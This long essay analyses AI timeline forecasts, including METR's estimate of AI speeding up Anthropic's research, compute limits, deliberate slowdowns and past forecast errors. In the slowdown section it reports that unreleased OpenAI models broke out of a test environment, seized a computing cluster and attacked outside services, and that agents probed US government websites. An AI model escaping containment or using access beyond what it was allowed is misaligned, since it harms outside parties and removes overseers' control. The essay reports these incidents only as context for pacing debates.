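Much of the rise may instead have come in one step with Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the scores well. A forecaster who accepts this should project a slope of about 1.6 instead of 1.9, since Anthropic won't get the same jump every year.

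### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's data

According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited the higher score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

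Claude wrote a similarly large share of Anthropic's code, so the proportion of code that AI writes is a poor guide to acceleration. AI may still have helped Google DeepMind despite the steady index, because improvements get harder to find as software advances and AI may have offset that difficulty. In that case, progress would have slowed without AI, but a forecaster would still have no reason to raise the company's growth rate.

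Seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview reported by The News International that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company may have seen a real change after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI contributed to progress, not that it sped progress up. One remark without figures is weak evidence against a measured trend, but it is a reason not to assume that October's result still holds.

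OpenAI's data on how often its agents succeed at research tasks don't directly show how much faster its researchers became. That depends on how long it takes to brief an agent and check its work. Suppose that this takes half an hour for a three-hour task, and that the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The expected time is

0.5 + (1 − p) × 3 hours

where p is the agent's success rate. With the 23% that OpenAI estimated for tasks of two to four hours in March 2026, this gives 2.8 hours, a speed-up of only 1.07. With October's 46%, it gives 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4. Agents that are slightly more reliable than is needed to justify checking them can therefore go quite quickly from nearly useless to a real help. The sum ignores partial successes and the option of running several agents at once, both of which would raise the gain. It also ignores the help that people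 often gave along the way, which would lower it.

### Naam's objection to benchmark horizons

Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that work inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter time horizons than benchmarks imply. He gives a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success for OpenAI's agents. Mythos's horizon on METR's tests, at the same success rate, is about four hours, which is 15 times as long, or nearly four doublings. If horizons double every four months, a forecast that starts from the internal figure reaches any given horizon about 16 months later than one that starts from the benchmark. The slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon would make the delay longer. At Google, 88% of code changes still needed a person, which also suggests that benchmarks overstate horizons, though this figure can't be converted into a horizon.

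Much of the difference in level may arise because OpenAI's task times come from people who know the code. Wiblin suggested that such people sometimes need only a tenth of the time that METR's professionals take. If that were always true, OpenAI's 16 minutes would correspond to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, fairly close to Mythos's four hours. It would not explain the slow growth.

Naam's figures are still consistent with a large speed-up in research. OpenAI's 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, yet in the calculation above the researcher's gain grew from 7% to about 40%, because people can benefit from agents that fail half the time if they check the results. An automated coder has to replace those people, so it must be highly reliable on long tasks. Naam's argument is a good reason to expect the automated coder later than you would predict from benchmark horizons,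 but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up research.

### Does experiment compute limit the gain?

If AI makes research labour ten or a hundred times as abundant, a company may still have to wait for chips to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this constraint using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at whether the companies bought much more computing per researcher when it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If they did, computing and research labour are probably substitutes.

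Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, in two ways and got opposite answers. Counting all research compute alike gave a σ well above 1, so labour could largely replace compute. When they instead counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models of the time, σ was close to zero, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

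Suppose, for example, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the fall in price, so σ is 2. Now suppose that the largest models have also become 100 times bigger. Each researcher can still afford the same number of full-size experiments, although each experiment costs ten times as much relative to pay. The company hasn't replaced expensive experiments with labour at all, so σ is 0 when measured by full-size experiments.

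The disagreement is therefore about which experiments teach researchers something useful about the next large model. If small experiments do, a company can run far more of them than it could ten years ago, and cheap AI labour can design them well. If only experiments near full size do, useful experiments get more expensive with each generation of models. Real research uses both, and ten years of data from four companies is too little to determine the proportion. None of those companies had a sudden hundredfold increase in labour, so applying the estimates to automated research also requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

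The next table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips. Compute and labour have equal weight in every row except the one for Greenblatt's formula.

| Assumption | 2.5 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairly strong complements, σ ≈ 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Greenblatt's formula, σ = 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 13 |
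| Substitutes, σ = 2 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 30 |

All the assumptions except fixed proportions give almost the same result for the labour gains that Kwa estimated. Anthropic's acceleration so far is some evidence against fixed proportions, if AI caused most of it, but it hardly helps to choose among the other assumptions. Their results diverge once AI does most of the research, and the choice among them matters most for forecasts of the period between the automated coder and superintelligence. METR found no bottleneck in experiment compute, but this finding covers only 12 months at Anthropic, so it is little evidence about the later period.

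Companies also keep adding chips. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by 1.6 annually even if labour stays the same. A company whose chip supply stopped growing would be constrained by compute much sooner.

### What a forecast can assume for each developer

A reasonable starting assumption for Anthropic is that progress is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A milestone that was 24 months away at the old pace would then be 12 months away, with a range of 8 to 18. These estimates assume the new pace stays constant. The wait would be shorter if better models speed up research further, and longer if part of the increase was a one-time jump or delayed gains from RL. The estimates apply best to milestones made up of well-specified tasks, such as the automated coder.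 There is much less evidence that research taste is improving twice as fast.

The public figures for Google DeepMind up to October 2026 support no acceleration, but Kavukcuoglu's remark justifies giving some weight to a recent change. OpenAI's agents were clearly becoming more useful, but its task data don't convert directly into a rate of progress, so a speedup range from slightly above 1 to Anthropic's figure seems fair. Meta and SpaceXAI could gain something by buying coding agents from other companies, but probably less than Anthropic gains, because Anthropic uses its strongest models before selling them and reserves a lot of computing power for itself.

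A forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone should not apply Anthropic's factor to the whole industry, because the figure for all developers was 1.4. A company that is catching up can improve twice as fast without the industry's best results improving at that rate. It would be better to project each leading company's progress from its current position and pace, then take the earliest date.

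Forecasters can also easily count AI's help twice. A trend fitted to models from 2026 already includes the speedup from using AI to build them, so extending that trend and then multiplying the pace by 1.7 for AI assistance makes the forecast much too early. Only an uplift beyond the 2026 level should shorten the remaining time, and that depends on how good developers' own agents become and how much computing power developers keep giving them.

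## How would a deliberate slowdown by developers change the dates?

A company whose AI has greatly sped up its research can still choose to go more slowly than it could. Both the April 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic and the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues set that possibility aside. The update includes the condition "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in parentheses in its text but omits it from its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title therefore reads as an unconditional prediction, which the forecasters did not make.

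Allowing for a possible slowdown can change a milestone from likely to unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and zero with one. If the chance of a slowdown is q, the overall chance is 0.6 × (1 − q), which falls below one half once q is more than one in six.

Leaving out the condition also makes a forecast hard to score. If 2027 ends without the milestone, critics may count the forecast as wrong even if every developer stopped for half the year. The forecasters could also blame a miss on a minor pause. The condition therefore needs to define "substantial" with a number, such as a total delay of more than three months.

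### What developers said and did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. That month, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters, and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident led OpenAI to halt some of its RL training for two weeks. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety.

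OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei made a public case for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

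- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

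Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", but that statement does not commit his company to anything. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis as a supporter. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind but no longer runs it, so his support is weaker evidence of what the laboratory will do.

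Two weeks later, OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The pause did not hold up new models for long. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called it the latest frontier model.

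On 30 November, both companies announced further plans. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work. OpenAI proposed that the whole industry be required to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability levels. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

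While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, METR was finding that his company, Anthropic, had roughly doubled its speed. This is consistent with his essay, which gives acceleration as a reason to slow down. But METR's results would not have supported a forecaster who lowered Anthropic's growth rate after reading the essay. METR finished before the November announcements, so its finding can't show whether the measures announced then work. If Anthropic did halve its speed, it would only return to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025.

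### From a slower pace to a later date

The distance to a milestone can be measured in months of progress at the present pace. If all developers go at a fraction p of that pace for s months, then return to it,

delay = s × (1 − p)

provided that the milestone doesn't arrive during the slowdown. The table shows the results for a milestone that is two years away at the present pace.

| What all developers do | Delay | Milestone arrives after |
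|---|---|---|
| Stop for six weeks | 1.5 months | 25.5 months |
| Go at half pace for one year | 6 months | 30 months |
| Stop for six months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Go at half pace for two years | 12 months | 36 months |
| Go at half pace until the milestone | 24 months | 48 months |

Amodei argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. To delay this milestone by two years, developers would have to work at half pace until then. Anthropic's six-week postponement belongs in the first row only if its rivals also postpone by six weeks.

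A forecaster can also model a slowdown by stretching a whole scenario's timeline. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that rate, each month in the scenario takes about a month and a half. The period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same conversion works for a deliberate slowdown, though the shortfall they measured was not deliberate.

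The delay formula still holds if AI is accelerating its own development, as long as the pace of progress depends only on how good AI already is. A year at half pace makes the progress that would otherwise take six months, so every later milestone is reached six months later, however fast progress is by then.

The delay is shorter if something else keeps improving during the slowdown. Suppose new chips double the pace of progress every year and keep arriving whether or not developers use them fully. Spending the first year at half pace then delays a milestone two years away by only about two months, because developers make up most of the lost ground later, when they have far more chips. If the half-pace year comes second, the delay is about four months. A slowdown that also stops companies from buying chips would have longer-lasting effects than one that only restricts training.

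When developers slow by different amounts, the first to arrive sets the date:

arrival = the smallest value of Wᵢ + sᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is developer i's own distance from the milestone. Suppose three companies are 24, 27 and 36 months away. If only the leader works at half pace for a year, it needs 30 months, but the second company arrives after 27, so the delay is three months. If the second company slows in the same way, the leader still arrives first, after 30 months, and the delay is six months. The third company is too far behind to change either result. An agreement therefore needs to include only the leader and any developers close enough to overtake it, although a company left out might catch up faster by hiring the others' staff or winning their customers.

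Anthropic's 14-day wait works differently, because the company can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If each new model makes research 5% faster than the last, a two-week wait delays progress by less than a day. If a new model made research three times as fast, the same wait would delay progress by more than nine days. Under the rule, one model can also help build the next at most 26 times a year. Anthropic wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lower that maximum to between four and six. Such rules would barely change when an automated coder arrives, but they could considerably lengthen the period of rapid self-improvement that forecasters expect afterward.

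### Moving resources once AI passes a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, considers "pacing" too vague and proposes a more specific meaning. The government and companies would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. It could use them to spread existing capabilities, by serving more customers and building new applications, or to make further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or on society's defences against misuse.

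The proposal is conditional, so it imposes little burden if automated research never becomes dangerous. It also leaves the hardest decision for later, because IFP gives no values for the thresholds and recommends careful analysis to set them.

In the AI Futures Model of Lifland and colleagues, a developer that slowed down by moving resources elsewhere would need the same effective compute to reach a milestone, but would take longer to get there. The model fixes how computing power is divided, so a user would have to add a rule that cuts experiment compute and AI labour once AI passes a chosen threshold. The dates of milestones before the threshold wouldn't change. If the threshold were the automated coder, only the superhuman AI researcher and later milestones would be delayed.

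The growth equation gives a rough idea of how far the dates would move. Suppose a company moves three-quarters of its research effort elsewhere, λ is 0.6, and software and training compute each supplied half of progress before AI began to help. Software progress falls to 0.25^0.6, or about 44%, of what it would have been.

| Software progress without the rule | Total pace without the rule | Total pace with the rule |
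|---|---|---|
| At its old speed | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| At five times its old speed | 3.0 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the rule nearly halves the pace, but AI still improves 1.6 times as fast as it used to. This fits IFP's remark that paced research might still bring much faster progress than today's. In the first row, ending all software research would only halve the pace, because training runs keep growing. To slow progress further, a government would also have to limit training compute.

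A fuller model would include the effects of the redirected resources. Serving more customers earns money for chips, which could later speed up research. Safety research might satisfy the conditions for lifting the restriction. In both cases the slowdown would be partly temporary, even if nobody had set an end date.

### Competition and investors

Rivals may not join a slowdown, which gives developers a reason to end it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause as harmful to its competitive position and calls for common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

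The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower hurries to catch up. In that last case, according to the column, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower, but a smaller supply of chips does not. If this is right, shared evidence about incidents like the Hugging Face attack may do more to preserve a slowdown than export controls, though a two-player model leaves out much of a race between several companies and two governments.

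Investors have so far tolerated short delays. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already listed the postponed pretraining among the risks in its October prospectus. When the company announced it again on 30 November, its shares rose about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the news, but they evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. Anthropic had also released new models in September and November. Investors might react very differently to a year without one.

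### Governments and verification

A law could remove the fear that rivals will cheat, but US President Donald Trump opposes one that slows progress. He said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Companies can't easily make a private agreement instead, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

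Inspection has more official support than speed limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Amodei also calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to stop altogether unless it comes to believe that it can't build AI safely.

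Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. Satellites could count missiles for Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Even Anthropic's delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that the 14-day rule exempts safety work, which Anthropic defines for itself.

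Evaluators embedded in the companies could check such things. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that companies are giving them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity and other tests. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI has published it for its base models, which are the models pretraining produces. A limit on perplexity alone would still let companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which has supplied much of the recent progress.

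### Putting a probability on a slowdown

Forecasters have published many dates that assume no slowdown, but hardly any estimates of how likely one is. Mowshowitz says collective action is possible but doesn't give a probability. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. So missing that milestone would not by itself show that a slowdown had worked.

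A forecaster who has to supply the probabilities should separate short interruptions, which have already happened, from a lasting slowdown by all the leading companies, which has not. Suppose that someone gives a 70% chance to interruptions that cost one month in total, 20% to a year at half pace, and 10% to a two-year stop. The average delay is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 4.3 months

More than half of that average comes from the two-year stop, even though it is the least likely of the three. A small change in its probability therefore moves the average more than anything the companies have announced so far.

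## When forecasts missed, was a wrong assumption about strategy the cause?

A forecaster can predict a company's plans exactly and still be wrong by years if the plans work much better or worse than expected. Old forecasts give some evidence of whether forecasters more often misjudge the plans or how well they will work.

### Dividing an error into four parts

A forecast of a test score or a milestone date can go wrong in four places:

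- Inputs: how much money, computing power and staff developers had.
- Direction: what developers used them for.
- Returns: how much progress the work produced.
- Measurement: whether a test or estimate meant what forecasters took it to mean.

An error about research direction is always an error about strategy, but an error about inputs is only partly one, because investors and chip factories limit how much a company can choose to spend. An error about a deliberate slowdown could count as an error about inputs if developers buy fewer chips, or about direction if they use the chips for something else.

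For a skill that developers can work on directly, the parts roughly multiply:

measured gain = inputs × share aimed at the skill × returns × measurement factor

In an invented example, a forecaster expects a laboratory to spend $100 million, put 10% of it into mathematics, and gain one point on a mathematics test per million dollars spent on the subject, or 10 points in total. The laboratory actually spends $120 million, puts 50% of it into mathematics, and gains 1.5 points per million, or 90 points. If the test is fair, the result is nine times the forecast because 1.2 × 5 × 1.5 = 9. The factor of five comes from the error about research direction, which accounts for 73% of the miss on a logarithmic scale.

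Forecast dates usually depend on their assumptions in a more complicated way. A forecaster can then correct one assumption at a time, rerun the calculation and see how far the date moves, although the size of each shift depends somewhat on the order of the corrections.

In practice, the direction of research is hard to separate from its returns, because developers put their effort where they expect good results. Wiblin says companies concentrated their RL on coding partly because RL works well on code. A forecaster who underestimated how well it works would probably also have underestimated how much effort companies would put into it.

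### MATH and the Olympiad

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best AI score on it was then 6.9%. The median forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

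The result came from Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM language model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google had Minerva answer each question many times and used the most common answer as its final one. Comparing the scores at each step gives a rough estimate of how much of the forecast error each step accounts for.

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
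| PaLM, largest version | 8.8% |
| Minerva, smallest version, with less than a sixtieth as many weights | 14.1% |
| Minerva, largest version, one answer per question | 33.6% |
| Minerva, largest version, most common of many answers | 50.3% |

PaLM was one of the largest models of its time, yet it scored below the forecast, so underestimating model size did not cause the forecasters' error. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM because Google had trained Minerva on mathematics. In 2021, Steinhardt and the other creators of MATH had calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40% on the benchmark through size alone, which is impractical. A high score therefore depended on some laboratory trying something other than making models larger.

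The main error was therefore most likely about research direction. But even someone who knew Google's plan would have had to guess that a modest amount of extra training would nearly quadruple PaLM's score. We can't tell from the median forecast of 12.7% whether the forecasters doubted that a laboratory would try this or doubted that it would work. Chance also affected the size of the miss, because Google published Minerva on the last day that counted.

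Steinhardt's other questions only loosely fit an explanation based on effort. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures. Large companies had less commercial reason to work on that problem, but it may also just be harder.

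Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The organisers later reported that the superforecasters' average estimate for an Olympiad gold by 2025 was 2.3%, and the experts' was 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025.

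Each of these percentages combines a guess about whether a leading laboratory will make a serious attempt with a guess about whether the attempt will succeed. A forecast of 8% could come from an 80% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance of success, or from a 20% chance of an attempt and a 40% chance of success. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was mainly wrong about the chance of success, as in the first case, or about the chance of an attempt, as in the second.

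### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. It is too early to judge that date, but people can already check the assumptions behind it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, checked them in a 2026 retrospective, which a reader quotes in the comments on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*.

Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had more or less predicted the boom in data centres, coming close on how much developers would spend and how much computation each dollar would buy. They had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which made each run use more computation than extra chips alone would have provided. Their serious mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%.

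A 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7 over five years, whereas a 200% gain multiplies it by 243, 65 times as much. How much this difference changes a forecast date depends on how fast training compute grows. If training compute triples every year, effective compute grows 3.9-fold annually with the smaller efficiency gain and ninefold with the larger one, so a forecast wait of 30 years shrinks to about 19. If training compute grows by 50% a year, the same correction shortens the 30-year wait to about 13 years.

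Updating the data in an existing model produced a shift of similar size. Davidson's model originally forecast AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project reports that with more recent data on compute and algorithms, the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is roughly a decade earlier, with no change in what the model assumes developers are trying to do.

Part of the mistake was in measurement. Cotra relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much less computation newer methods needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Progress on that image task turned out to be a poor predictor of progress on large language models.

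The rest looks like an error about returns, but strategy may explain some of it. Cotra's projection had no term for research effort, so the faster progress in algorithms could have come from learning more per experiment or from companies running far more experiments. Some of the gain also came from choices about research direction, such as work on better training data and RL. The 200% figure combines all of these. The report did spell out the strategic assumption that developers would pay for much larger training runs, and Cotra was right about that.

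Simpler forecasts made twenty years earlier may turn out to be closer. Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of it by 2028. Both forecasts started from the brain's computing power and didn't need a detailed account of companies' plans. However, people remember these two partly because their dates now look good, and Moravec used the same method to get his first date of 2010.

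Critics also look to forecasters' motives to explain the misses. One reader of Astral Codex Ten used to think people predicted early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thinks bias pushed the estimates later. A commenter in the same discussion warns that guessing at forecasters' motives is more misleading than looking at their statements and records. An ordinary mistake about one growth rate is enough to explain most of the error in this case.

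### AI 2027's dates move later

The milestones in *AI 2027* are still in the future, so its forecasters' errors can be seen only in their revisions. The simpler of their two original methods, at its median settings, gave January 2027 as the date for the superhuman coder. In December 2025, their new model gave December 2031, also at its median settings. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

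| Change | Effect on the date | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year later | Returns and measurement |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years later | Returns |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year later | Inputs |
| Experiment compute included as a limit on research | about 1 year later | Returns |

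In the first row, 0.6 years of the shift came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The comparison left out the 50% horizons, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well, so a different measure would have produced a smaller shift.

The two years in the second row had several causes. The old method assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. It did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and its creators had not noticed they were making this assumption. The method also overestimated how much AI would help early on. When AI was halfway to the superhuman coder, the method set its speed-up halfway to the full value on a logarithmic scale. Lifland's full speed-up for software was 8.5, so the halfway value would be about 2.9. A bug in the calculation accounted for half of the difference between the old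 and new estimates of early help, and the choice of method accounted for the other half.

At most one of the five years in the revision concerns strategy, and even that is doubtful. A company's compute and staff might grow more slowly because it chooses to spend less, but the AI Futures Project also expects a slowdown because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The revision did not change the leading company's assumed goals. The group says better modelling moved its forecast dates more than new evidence did.

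The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's. Lifland had distrusted the original model, and his median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the model's was December 2028. In December 2025, his median for the similar automated coder was mid-2032, about two years later, while the model's median had moved about five years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in news reports about the change in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. To reduce confusion, the project's website now uses Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's.

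### The dates move earlier again

By April 2026, both forecasters had moved their forecasts for the automated coder earlier by at least a year and a half. Kokotajlo reports two large changes: he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one.

A horizon of three work-years is 12.6 doublings from a horizon of about one hour, which was roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6. A horizon of one work-year is 11 doublings away. At a constant pace, the lower threshold and shorter doubling time together cut the wait from 69 months to 44. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those 25 months, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's own median moved less than this because his model doesn't assume a constant pace.

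The lower requirement is a correction to measurement, since it concerns what a given horizon means. The shorter doubling time is harder to classify because it partly reflects a change in measurement, METR's new task set, and partly the fast results of new models. Those results came from both RL's high returns and companies' decision to aim it at coding. But the *AI 2027* forecasters had already assumed that companies would concentrate on coding, so that decision can't have surprised them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar revision, made because several models in a row beat the writer's expectations and agents completed some easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years.

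The August 2026 update moved the dates only slightly. Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers gave similar dates for the automated coder. The group again compared events with the scenario and found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

That comparison revealed a clear mistake about strategy. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority. AI Futures Project concludes that this had probably not happened. Yet the scenario's estimate that China would be about six months behind was close to the seven months the group measured. Dean's forecast also misjudged how OpenAI would divide its chips, and that mistake did not lead to revised dates either. Several wrong guesses about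 what everyone else will do need not change a forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone.

The group's estimate of AI's help with research changed far more. After the first grading, in February 2026, Second Thoughts pointed out that this help was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point. The overall figure of 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction. One grader replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. In November, METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

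### November 2026

METR's report led to the largest revision. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried several ways of extrapolating from the new evidence.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
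|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of AI's help per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

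Like the August forecast, all five methods assume no deliberate slowdown, so this assumption can't explain the revision. The forecast changed almost entirely because of returns, in particular how much AI's help speeds up AI research. METR's figures imply that this help makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Others had also expected much less, including Greenblatt, who according to Zvi had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

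The December 2025 and November 2026 revisions therefore disagree about how much AI helps early on. In 2025 the group added two years to its forecast for the superhuman coder because it decided that its earlier forecast had exaggerated this help. If software supplies half of AI progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast, which is not far below the halfway value of 2.9 that the group had abandoned as too optimistic.

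Strategy could still explain a little of the surprise. The AI Futures Model keeps the division of a company's chips fixed, so if Anthropic moved chips from serving customers to research, the model would underestimate its progress. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, at least 51% of Anthropic's computing budget went to uses other than serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 66% a year later. If research's share grew in the same proportion, Greenblatt's formula would make research about 12% faster. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall pace would rise by about 6%, compared with the doubling that METR estimated.

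Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in real research. If so, this may also account for part of the revision, and the new dates are too early. thezvi argues instead that forecasters had reacted too slowly to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. Six weeks before METR's report, the technical report for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

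### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

The revisions above come from one small group. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several kinds of people with what happened.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
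| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
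| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

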